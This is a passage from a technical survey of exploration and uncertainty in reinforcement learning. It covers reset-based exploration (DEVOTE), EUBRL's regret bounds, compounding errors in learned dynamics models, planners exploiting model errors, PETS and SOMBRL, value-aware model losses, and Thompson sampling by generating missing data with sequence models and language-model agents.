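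$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0.$$

The main experiments apply a reset with $\lambda = 0.5$ every 250,000 steps. Resets leave the base network's parameters unchanged, so the agent does not forget the task. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, stronger resets led the agent to visit more of the maze. Without resets, a growing share of units became almost inactive and exploration stalled. Inactive units do not fully explain the stall, because a moderate reset almost eliminated them and the agent still explored too little.

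Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four baselines, with five runs each. One baseline, soft actor-critic (SAC), is a standard algorithm that explores through randomness in its policy. The other three add RND, Thompson sampling with prior functions, or a bonus based on uncertainty in a learned model of the environment (SOMBRL) to SAC. The first three environments had no rewards, so they measured the share of possible positions or velocities that the agent reached.

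| Environment | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, size 50 | 500,000 | DEVOTE level with the best baseline |
| Spiral maze | 5 million | DEVOTE best; Thompson sampling did well and RND failed |
| Cheetah, a running robot | 5 million | DEVOTE best; RND and SOMBRL improved on SAC |
| AntMaze, a walking robot that must go round a wall | 40 million | DEVOTE had the highest return; RND was the only baseline to reach the goal |
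| PickAndPlace, a robot arm that must move a cube | 40 million | DEVOTE had the highest return |

Thompson sampling gave little benefit on DeepSea in this test, although the ensemble with prior functions solved large grids in bsuite. The bsuite version rewards the agent for reaching one corner, whereas this test has no reward and counts how many cells the agent visits.

Removing one component at a time showed that separating the losses helped in all three reward-free environments. The cosine priors mattered little on DeepSea, where each cell has its own input and almost any random function can distinguish them. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, while the priors and the separate losses mattered most in Cheetah.

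The comparison gives DEVOTE one advantage, because Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose its length scale for each environment after a preliminary test of exploration, while the baselines used shared settings. The choice of length scale had a strong effect in the spiral maze and on Cheetah. Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantees for calibration or exploration, that they tested only inputs such as positions and velocities, and that their simple smoothness assumption may not suit images or other complex inputs.

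DEVOTE's exploration signal is also closer to a novelty bonus than its name suggests. Neither the corrector nor $m$ learns from rewards, so the signal depends on how unfamiliar the reachable states are, not on whether they could affect the task. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe RND as a simple case of the same idea, with one random function instead of several. An agent using DEVOTE could also spend time on new paper bags if their colour were part of its input.

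### EUBRL and guarantees for bonuses

Bonuses can have strong guarantees when the number of states is small enough to list. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, start from the observation that adding a bonus to an unreliable reward estimate leaves the error in place. Their agent gives the estimate less weight when it is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = (1 - p)\,\hat r(s,a) + p\,e(s,a), \qquad p = \frac{e(s,a)}{e_{\max}},$$

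where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $e$ measures epistemic uncertainty about the reward and the next state, and $e_{\max}$ is its maximum. Suppose $e_{\max}$ is 1 and $e$ is 0.9. Reward estimates of 0.1 and 0.9 then become 0.82 and 0.90, so their difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.08. With an ordinary additive bonus, the difference would stay at 0.8. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs and finds the best policy for the average model with these adjusted rewards.

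For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, Ma and Lee prove that with high probability regret is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best rate that any algorithm can achieve, and it dominates once $T$ reaches $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$. With 100 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99, that takes 200 million steps. They also prove a nearly optimal limit on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than a chosen amount worse than the best one.

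The theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions, bounded rewards and a large enough scale for the uncertainty term. The Bayesian versions also need a prior whose influence fades as data arrive and under which uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials. Ma and Lee show that a confidently wrong prior can make the agent choose the worse of two actions indefinitely. A common prior for rewards with unknown variance can also break the proof, because uncertainty under this prior can vanish too quickly if the rewards never vary. Ma and Lee still used it in their experiments because it adapts to differences in noise.

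On Chain, a small standard problem, EUBRL earned an average of 3,473, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling over models. Two earlier bonus methods earned 3,465 and 3,462, and their differences from EUBRL are within the margin of error. On a noisy version of DeepSea, EUBRL with a prior that encouraged exploration solved the task in all 20 runs at every size tested.

Thompson sampling over models scaled poorly even on the ordinary DeepSea grid, which seems to contradict the estimate of $2N$ episodes. Ma and Lee suggest that it sampled too often and kept exploring unnecessarily. Another likely reason is that the estimate is for an agent that already knows the layout of the grid, whereas their agents had to learn where every action leads.

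EUBRL finds its policy by calculating a value for every state, which is impossible when the states are images or long lists of measurements. Ma and Lee leave extending it to neural networks for future work, because that would require reliable uncertainty estimates and an efficient way to plan with them.

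## Planning through a learned model

EUBRL calculates a value for every state, which a robot with a camera cannot do because almost every image is new. An agent can instead learn a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and use it to compare sequences of actions before taking any of them. One common method, model predictive control, repeats four steps:

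1. Propose many sequences of actions for the next $H$ time steps.
2. For each sequence, put the current state and the first action into the model, then put the predicted state and the second action back in, and continue to the end.
3. Add up the predicted rewards along each sequence.
4. Take only the first action of the best sequence, observe the real next state, and plan again from there.

Purely random sampling rarely finds a good long plan, so the cross-entropy method draws a few hundred action sequences, keeps roughly the best tenth, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. A dynamics model doesn't depend on the reward, so the agent can reuse it for a new task.

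### How errors grow

A prediction $h$ steps ahead applies the model $f$ to its own output:

$$\hat s_{t+h} = f(\dots f(f(s_t, a_t), a_{t+1}) \dots, a_{t+h-1}).$$

Each step therefore starts from a state that already contains all the earlier errors, as *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) points out. Suppose the model's error on a single step is at most $\epsilon$, and a gap between two states grows by a factor of at most $L$ per step. The error $e_h$ after $h$ steps then satisfies $e_{h+1} \le L e_h + \epsilon$, so

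$$e_H \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a bound of this kind to Asadi and colleagues. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the limit is 0.10 if $L$ is 0.9, 0.50 if $L$ is 1 (the errors add up), and 11.6 if $L$ is 1.1. The case where $L$ is 0.9 resembles a pendulum coming to rest, and the case where it is 1.1 resembles a pole balanced on its end. A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a long simulation will be accurate.

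The network's design also affects whether errors explode in simulated trajectories. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that they did in 16 of 18 tests, and that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, consistently prevented this.

### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

An action sequence can have a high predicted reward because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward. A planner that picks the sequence with the highest prediction selects for both, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. A longer search gives the planner more overestimated sequences to choose from. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model".

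In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect by carrying out the current plan after every round of search. In their Wall task, the agent must pass through a door between two rooms to reach a place shown in a goal image. They used DINO-WM, a published world model that predicts features of future images, and searched with the cross-entropy method, using 300 sequences per round.

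| Rounds of search | Share of 148 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 (the best result) | 56% |
| 30 (the standard setting) | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted distance from the goal kept falling over the standard 30 rounds. In all 61 problems that allowed a comparison, the plan that failed had a lower predicted distance than an earlier plan that succeeded. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, this share was at most 8%, so a long search is not always harmful.

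*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some wrong rankings are almost unavoidable. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $\mathcal T$. A learned model $\mathcal T'$ is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

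With finitely many states and actions, and policies that can vary continuously, this is true of every model that does not rank all policies correctly, except those that give every policy the same value. The theorem does not imply that a planner will choose a wrongly ranked policy, or that the loss would be large if it did.

A second theorem limits the size of the reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions for any state and action. The model and the truth cannot disagree about two policies by more than $\epsilon$ each if

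$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\epsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\epsilon)^2 + 4\epsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the effective planning horizon. With $\epsilon = 1$, the longest safe horizon is 11 steps if $\delta$ is 0.01 and 101 steps if $\delta$ is 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far requires a model 100 times as accurate. But an agent cannot measure $\delta$ from its data, because the maximum includes actions it has never tried.

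### Keeping one model along a trajectory

The outcome of a plan also depends on how errors at different steps are related. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps across a floor that pushes it sideways by one unit per step. The push is either always to the right or always to the left, with equal probability, and the robot has no data on which.

If the agent simulates the journey by drawing one push direction and keeping it throughout, the robot ends 100 units to the right or left. If the agent instead draws a new direction at every step, most of the pushes cancel.

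| Simulation | Standard deviation of the end point | Chance of ending at least 50 to the right |
|---|---|---|
| One direction for the whole journey | 100 | 50% |
| New direction at every step | 10 | About 3 in 10 million |

Both simulations make the same prediction for any single step, but they lead to different plans. Suppose the agent loses 1,000 if it ends 50 or more units to the right, and a railing that prevents this costs 10. The expected loss without the railing is 500 in the first simulation and 0.0003 in the second, so the agent would install the railing only if it planned with the first. An agent planning with the second would also see no value in observing the first step, although that step would reveal the direction of the other 99.

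If the floor really pushed in a random direction at each step, it would be correct to draw a new direction every time. A simulation should therefore redraw chance events at every step, but draw fixed, unknown quantities once and keep those values throughout.

### PILCO and PETS

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) is one of two algorithms that helped to establish planning with uncertain models and are now mainly of historical interest. It starts from a few random movements, fits a Gaussian process as its dynamics model, and predicts a distribution over states for each later time step. It then adjusts the policy by gradient descent to lower the expected cost, runs the new policy on the real system, and refits the model. To keep the calculation manageable, it replaces each predicted distribution with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, which is called moment matching.

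Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, tested PILCO on swinging up and balancing a pole attached to a moving cart. PILCO succeeded in 94.52% of simulated trials. It never succeeded without the model's uncertainty, using only its mean prediction, because predictions far from the data were essentially arbitrary and didn't show how to improve the policy. On a real cart, PILCO learned the task from 17.5 seconds of experience.

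PILCO explored without a separate bonus. Its cost function levels off far from the target, so when the predicted state is far away, a wide distribution with some chance of reaching the target has a lower expected cost than a narrow one.

But PILCO treats model uncertainty as independent noise at every step, and Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this can underestimate the uncertainty. For the robot on the sloping floor, PILCO would give a standard deviation of 10 instead of 100. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares moment matching with sampling whole functions, which keeps the same dynamics throughout each simulated trajectory.

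In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. Each network in their algorithm, PETS, outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance represents chance. Each network also learns from its own bootstrapped dataset, so disagreement between networks represents missing knowledge. PETS simulates 20 trajectories for each proposed sequence of actions. One version, TS1, picks a network at random at every step, while another, TS∞, keeps the same network for the whole trajectory.

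Keeping the network fixed also lets the agent separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance between the networks' average end points is epistemic, and the average variance within each network is aleatoric. With one network for each direction of push, the whole variance of 10,000 under TS∞ would correctly be classed as epistemic.

On a simulated running task, PETS matched soft actor-critic and PPO, two standard algorithms that learn without a dynamics model, with 1/8 and 1/125 as much data, respectively. These learning curves, too, show only the highest reward reached so far. The choice of model mattered most. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except balancing the pole, and a single network without uncertainty did worst. More elaborate ways of simulating the uncertainty, including the two versions of trajectory sampling, brought only minor gains.

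This is weak evidence against keeping one model per trajectory. PETS replanned after every step, so it could often correct mistakes about the later steps of a plan. It also maximised average reward, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. The agent whose dynamics model Malik and colleagues recalibrated was of this type.

### Averaging over uncertainty, seeking it or avoiding it

Let $J(\pi, f)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under model $f$, let $p(f \mid D)$ be the posterior over models, and let $\mathcal M$ be a set of plausible models. An agent can use the same uncertainty in three ways:

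$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Average:}\quad & \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p(f \mid D)}\big[J(\pi, f)\big],\\
\text{Seek:}\quad & \arg\max_\pi\; \max_{f \in \mathcal M} J(\pi, f),\\
\text{Avoid:}\quad & \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{f \in \mathcal M} J(\pi, f).
\end{aligned}$$

PETS uses the first objective. Suppose the bakery is planning a month of promotions and doesn't know whether customers who try a new loaf will come back. Two models, one for each possibility, are equally likely, and they predict these monthly profits in thousands:

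| Plan | Customers return | Customers do not return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Small promotion | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Large promotion | 11 | −1 | 5 |

An agent that averages chooses the small promotion, an optimistic agent chooses the large one, and a pessimistic agent chooses neither. Optimism suits an agent that can keep gathering data, because it can use a disappointing result to correct the model. But an optimistic agent can still give up more earnings than necessary to get information. For example, if either promotion would resolve the uncertainty, starting with the small one earns 14 on average over two months, while starting with the large one earns 13.

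Pessimism is common in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent must choose a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot discover its mistakes by acting. If the posterior were exact, the small promotion would still be the best one-off choice for a bakery that wants the highest average profit. The case for pessimism is that the posterior is usually wrong and the planner selects plans whose value the model overestimates.

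The optimistic objective is hard to compute, because the agent has to search over models as well as policies. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, replace the search with a bonus:

$$\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x_t, u_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(x_t, u_t)\|\Big], \qquad x_{t+1} = \mu(x_t, u_t) + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action, $\mu$ the model's mean prediction, $\sigma$ its epistemic standard deviation and $w_t$ random noise. With neural networks, $\sigma$ comes from disagreement within an ensemble. If $\lambda$ is zero, the agent ignores uncertainty, and if it is very large, the agent goes wherever the networks disagree, regardless of reward.

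Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian process models and a suitable $\lambda$, the objective is very unlikely to underestimate the true value of any policy. Regret over $N$ episodes then grows no faster than $\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma_N$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. An earlier method has a bound smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{\Gamma_N}$, but that method doesn't scale to large problems. In their neural network experiments, Sukhija and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ automatically, so the theorem does not directly cover those results.

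The bonus adds standard deviations along the path, which exaggerates uncertainty when the errors are independent. The sum is correct when the errors all have the same cause, as on the sloping floor, where 100 steps with a standard deviation of 1 each give a total of 100. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so the bonus is large enough whatever the dependence between steps, though it leads to some unnecessary exploration.

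SOMBRL helped most when rewards were rare. It solved sparse-reward versions of two simple control tasks that methods without the bonus failed to solve. On tasks with images as input, it mostly matched Dreamer, which trains a policy inside a learned model, but it scored points on the Atari game Venture, where Dreamer scored none. Sukhija and colleagues also used SOMBRL to teach a radio-controlled car to drift into a parking place in 20 trials. Without the bonus, the same method succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay still. In simulation with frequent rewards, the method did about equally well with and without the bonus. Diaz-Bone and colleagues later used SOMBRL as a baseline for DEVOTE.

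The proof bounds the gap between a policy's value under the mean model and its true value, so reversing the sign of the bonus gives a pessimistic objective:

$$\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x_t, u_t) - \lambda\,\|\sigma(x_t, u_t)\|\Big].$$

With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting one standard deviation from the bakery's average profits gives 5, 3 and −1, the same as the worst-case profits. Whenever uncertainty is too high, MOReL, an offline method, instead sends the simulated agent to a state it can never leave.

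These methods depend on $\sigma$ being large where the model is wrong. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites COMBO, an offline method whose developers reported that unreliable uncertainty estimates hurt performance in some settings. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports more encouraging results. With layer normalisation, a single threshold on ensemble uncertainty reliably separated the regions with severe errors from the rest.

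### Models that only predict values

A contrary position holds that a model need not predict the next state accurately, as long as it predicts values well. The bakery's model can ignore the colour of its paper bags if the colour has no effect on profit, which leaves more of the network's capacity for things that do. MuZero, a planning algorithm first known for board games and Atari, trains its model in this way. For a value function $V$, a simple loss of this kind is

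$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat x \sim \hat p}[V(\hat x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P}[V(x')]\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's distribution over next states and $P$ the true one. A model with a loss of zero can replace the real environment when the agent updates $V$ by one step.

In practice the agent sees only one next state at a time. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show what goes wrong when it compares one simulated state with one observed state. The expected squared difference is

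$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat x) - V(x'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat x)] - \mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big)^2 + \text{Var}[V(\hat x)] + \text{Var}[V(x')].$$

The middle term penalises the model for predicting varied outcomes, even when the true outcomes vary. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the model assigns probability $q$ to the better state. The expected loss is $60 - 20q$, which is 48 for the correct model and 40 for one that always predicts the better state. Training therefore leads to a predicted value of 10, although the true expected value is 6.

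Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, meaning that minimizing it does not necessarily produce a correct model. This sense of calibration is different from agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They correct the loss by drawing at least two simulated states and subtracting an estimate of the extra variance. Their printed formula subtracts the right amount for two states but too much for more than two.

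Training the value function with the same loss causes a second problem. Suppose two next states are equally likely, one worth 0 and the other 10. Because the simulated state and the observed state are independent draws, training moves the values of both states towards 5, even if the model is perfect. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend a standard loss for the value function and the corrected loss for the model.

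On small random decision problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoid robots but made less difference on simulated dogs. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under continuity conditions, a deterministic model can correctly predict expected values one step ahead even in a random environment. This result supports the usual design of MuZero-style agents.

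But correct average values are not enough for every purpose. If the reward were the robot's final distance to the right, a model with no sideways push would correctly predict an average of zero. The agent could not use that model to decide on the railing and would have to retrain it once falling mattered. A single value-aware model also doesn't estimate what the agent could learn. An ensemble of them might provide that estimate, but Voelcker and colleagues did not study exploration.

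### Can uncertainty warn the planner?

Tian and colleagues tested whether scores based on the world model's own predictions could identify failed plans. They measured how often a score rated a failed plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The predicted distance from the goal did so 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The best of several novelty scores reached 56% and 63%. The planner had already searched for plans whose predictions looked successful, so the failed plans' predictions looked normal.

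Most of the failures on Wall were traced to faulty data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model underestimates the agent's movement by half. The planner then chooses actions that are too large.

| Method on Wall, without replanning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard planner | 39% |
| Stopping at the best round | 56% |
| Penalty for ensemble disagreement | 61% |
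| Checking plans against their predicted states | 76% |
| Retraining on corrected positions | 82% |

The ensemble combined the original predictor with four retrained ones. The ensemble's penalty helped only partly, probably because networks trained on the same faulty positions share much of the resulting error.

The better method adds a small network that takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total of the five actions between them. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions do not match this total. This check adds at most about 3% to planning time. It brought no significant gain for the six planners that rarely lost a good plan, and for one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. It therefore makes sense to measure how often a planner loses good plans before adding the check.

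Replanning can hide the problem. On Wall, when each search stopped after 10 rounds and the agent could plan a second time, the standard planner solved 88% of problems and the planner with the check solved 89%. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

Predicted returns can be too high for reasons other than search. In a simulated navigation task, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that predicted returns exceeded actual returns by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans, although the two comparisons used different sets of models. Part of the gap was expected, because the value function was designed to estimate the upper end of the possible returns. Planning by gradients was not clearly worse than planning by sampling.

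Video models can also show where in an image their predictions are unreliable. In examples from *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), a model of a robot arm generated a carrot that appeared from nowhere, and its uncertainty map marked such invented objects in red. These examples test only video prediction. A planner would need the warnings to remain reliable after a search for plans with good predicted outcomes, and the scores on Wall and Cube failed under that kind of search.

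## Sequence models and language-model agents

A simulated journey across the sloping floor is right only if the agent keeps the same push direction from start to finish. An ensemble can do this by using the same member throughout. A sequence model is a network that predicts each item in a series from all the items before it. It keeps the direction consistent without members, because each outcome it generates becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Language models are sequence models for text.

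### Generating the missing outcomes

In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) use this property to explore. They treat uncertainty as missing data, because an owner who already had the next hundred days of sales for every product would have nothing left to find out.

Suppose someone trains a sequence model on sales records from many towns, half of which like rye. When the model generates sales for a new town, each rye outcome shifts its prediction for the next day, just as a real outcome would. A generated run of 100 days therefore has about 90 sell-outs or about 10, and almost never 50. Each run is effectively a sample of one type of town, although the network has no variable for the town and no distribution over its weights.

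The agent keeps a table with a row for each action and a column for each of $T$ rounds. In every round it

1. copies the outcomes observed so far into the table;
2. picks an empty cell, draws an outcome for it from the model's prediction given the cells already filled, and repeats this until the table is full;
3. takes the action whose row has the highest average reward;
4. records the real outcome and discards the generated ones.

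If the model's predictions are exact, the chain rule of probability makes the completed table a draw from the posterior, so the agent is using Thompson sampling.

Two shortcuts look similar to this method but fail. The first is to generate a single outcome for each action and take the best. Suppose the agent is again choosing between rye and white rolls, and has already learned that its town dislikes rye. Rye still sells out in 10% of single draws, and white rolls fail to sell out in 25%. If the agent breaks ties at random, it chooses rye on 17.5% of days indefinitely, which lowers its average reward by 0.11 a day. The second shortcut is to generate many outcomes independently and average them. Before the agent has learned the town's taste, the average for rye is always close to 50%, below the 75% for white rolls, so the agent never tries rye. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the first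 shortcut explored endlessly and the second behaved like greedy choice. They point out that several earlier papers had used the first on problems with almost no noise in the rewards, where an agent can learn nearly everything about an action from a single outcome.

### From prediction loss to regret

Let $\ell(\hat p)$ be the model's expected log loss on one action's whole sequence of $T$ outcomes, and $\ell(p^*)$ the loss of a model that knows the true distribution of tasks. For $K$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues prove that

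$$\frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{T} \le \sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\big(\ell(\hat p) - \ell(p^*)\big)}.$$

The proof starts with a hypothetical world that behaves exactly as the model predicts. The agent's Thompson sampling is exact in this world, so the usual bound gives the first term. The second term accounts for the difference between this world and the real one, and it depends on the KL divergence between the true and predicted tables.

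The bound has no factor for compounding errors, even though an exploring agent chooses its own data. It assumes that different actions' outcomes are independent and that the order of each action's outcomes carries no information. Under these assumptions, the divergence over the full table is $K$ times the excess loss, regardless of the order in which the agent reveals the cells. The earlier bound by Wen and colleagues requires an accurate joint prediction in every round of the agent's own history, which a low loss on held-out data does not guarantee.

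However, the bound is useful only if the excess loss is very small. With ten actions and 500 rounds, the first term is 0.15. To keep the second at 0.1, the excess loss must be at most 0.002 nats over all 500 outcomes, or 0.000004 nats each. An excess of 0.001 nats per outcome would raise the second term to 1.58 and make the bound vacuous. The theorem is a good reason to train for low prediction loss, but it will rarely give a useful forecast of regret.

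The second term also does not shrink as $T$ grows. A model that wrongly rules out an action never collects the data that would correct it. Ruling out actions is useful when the model is right, because an action with a probability below $1/T$ of being the best gets less than one trial on average. If there are 1,000 news articles and 10,000 readers, and the headlines leave only 20 articles with a realistic chance of being the best, a second theorem lowers the bound on regret per reader from 0.59 to 0.18 for an exact model.

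Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extend the method to agents that see a description of each case before acting. The agent generates future cases as well as outcomes, fits a policy to the completed table, and applies that policy to the present case. It can use any fitting procedure, including one with resource or fairness constraints. Their bound has a similar penalty for prediction loss, and its first term depends on how uncertain the best policy's choices are for the cases that arise. The bound holds only if the agent knows the distribution of cases.

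The independence assumption rules out some of the most useful learning. A bakery whose model treats products as independent cannot use a day of rye sales to predict demand for spelt. The general algorithm allows dependence between options, but the experiments and the regret theorems for imperfect models leave it out.

### Tests with news headlines

Cai and colleagues tested the method on about 11,000 news articles. In each simulated task, the agent recommended one of ten new articles to each reader and learned only whether the reader clicked on it. Its sequence model combined a small language model, which processed the headlines, with a summary of earlier clicks. To save computation, the agent generated 500 outcomes per article instead of filling the whole table, and this made little difference to regret.

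The versions that used headlines had the lowest regret, though it was only modestly lower than that of Thompson sampling with a uniform prior and no headlines. On 2,280 articles that the model had not trained on, its intervals for each article's click rate contained the true rate at least as often as they should, whereas intervals from an ensemble of 50 networks contained it far too rarely. The ensemble's intervals reflect its members' disagreement about the average click rate of articles with a given headline. With enough training data the members would agree on that average, yet a new article's click rate could still be far above or below it. The sequence model learns how much articles vary around the average because its training data contain many outcomes for each article.

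In the version with reader descriptions, Zhang and colleagues tested several decision rules with the same trained network. Generating whole tables led to lower regret than greedy choice, epsilon-greedy or random choice weighted towards high predictions. Networks with lower prediction loss also had lower regret, as the theorem suggests.

Both sets of experiments assume plenty of complete records from earlier tasks. A real news site has click data only for the articles it chose to show, and its past choices may have depended on factors missing from the records.

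### When generated futures drift

An agent can rely on generated outcomes only if generating them does not, on average, change the prediction. For a history $h$ of $n$ outcomes and any later outcome $n+k$, the condition is

$$P(Y_{n+1}=y \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat Y}\big[P(Y_{n+k}=y \mid h, \hat Y_{n+1},\dots,\hat Y_{n+k-1})\big],$$

where the model generates the outcomes $\hat Y$ itself. This is the coherence condition for a model that updates by reading its own output. It applies when the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with patients in a randomised trial. Small violations matter because the agent generates long sequences. If each generated outcome raised the forecast by 0.1 percentage points on average, 100 of them would raise it by 10.

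Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the condition on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models learned in context, from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. In three synthetic experiments with a simple, known true process, the condition held over short generated sequences, but the predictions drifted over longer ones in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as it would under Bayesian updating. Falck and colleagues imagine a company that has data from 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the other 50. If the condition fails, the company's conclusion could depend on which patient the model generates first.

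These models are several generations old, so the size of their violations is of historical interest. But newer networks that learn in context can also be incoherent, as TabPFN was in the 2026 tests.

The regret theorem does not need a separate coherence condition, because any drift adds to the prediction loss. A designer should therefore measure loss on long sequences, where drift can build up, and compare the average generated forecast with the original one.

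### Learning to explore from many tasks

Some researchers think that an agent needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty, because a network trained on enough decision tasks will learn how to explore. The clearest example is the decision-pretrained transformer, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is trained to predict the best action in a task from a history of actions and rewards in that task.

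Log loss rewards the network for giving each action its posterior probability of being best. In the example with rye and white rolls, an ideal network would give each a 50% probability before any sales and give rye 90% after one sell-out. Cai and colleagues explain that an agent that draws its action from these probabilities is using Thompson sampling. The network still represents uncertainty, now as probabilities over actions.

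This takes much less computation than generating thousands of outcomes per decision. But the network does not predict the reward from each action, so it cannot be used to calculate the value of a trial. Zhang and colleagues report that Mukherjee and colleagues got better results from networks trained to predict rewards than from decision-pretrained transformers. The two approaches can also be combined, since a sequence model could generate tasks for training the faster network.

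The designer of the training tasks must know the best action in each one or have enough data to estimate it. If the targets are just the actions people took, the network learns to copy those people, including any failure to explore. The mix of tasks also acts as the prior. Suppose rye sells well in half of real towns but in only 1% of the training tasks. The network gives rye a 1% chance of being best, and observing white-roll sales never changes this estimate. In a town where rye sells well, the agent has a 74% chance of never trying it in 30 days.

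Reinforcement learning over many tasks does not require knowing the best actions, because the network learns whatever behaviour earns the most total reward. Each task must be long enough for exploration to increase that total. With the fair coin and the unknown one, trying the unknown coin first raises the expected total when there are ten flips. If every training task had a single flip, both coins would give an average reward of 0.5, and training would not favour exploration. Cai and colleagues note that these methods currently need more complex training and more data than methods that predict outcomes.

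General-purpose language models learn mostly from text, so they may not have learned to explore. Papers from 2024 and 2025 reported that they had difficulty with simple bandit problems. Those results, too, are now mainly historical, because today's models are far more capable and many are trained as agents on long tasks. More recent work tests models on decisions closer to their actual use, where gathering information takes resources.

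### Giving an agent explicit probabilities

A coding agent can run a program immediately or first check its assumptions about the data. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies such choices in three settings. In each, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, which is multiplied by a discount factor for every step that gathers information. The method estimates the relevant probabilities separately and puts them in the prompt, and the language model then decides what to do.

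In the first setting, one of three boxes contains a prize, and the agent can check a box or commit to one. According to Ding and colleagues, the optimal rule with discount $\gamma$ per check is to commit if some box has a probability above $\gamma$, and otherwise to check the most likely box. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, followed this rule in 94% of 100 cases when its prompt included the probabilities and it could reason before answering. Its average reward was 0.625, compared with 0.649 for the rule itself. When the model had the probabilities but could not reason, it matched the rule in 20% of cases. This is a better comparison than its 23% match without the probabilities, since it could hardly have done well with no way to know them.

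(The rule is not quite optimal with three boxes. If their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.62, the rule checks the first box, for an expected reward of 0.56, while committing to it at once would earn 0.60.)

In the second setting, the model answers factual questions and may look up information once. It should do so if

$$\gamma\, p_{\text{lookup}} \ge p_{\text{direct}},$$

where the two probabilities are its chances of being right with and without the lookup. Looking things up gave the right answer 57.8% of the time, so with a discount of 0.5 the model should answer directly only if it is more than 29% sure. To estimate $p_{\text{direct}}$, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and fitted an increasing function from its stated confidence to its observed accuracy. This cut the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The second figure is less impressive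 than it looks, because a base-rate forecaster would also do well on this measure.

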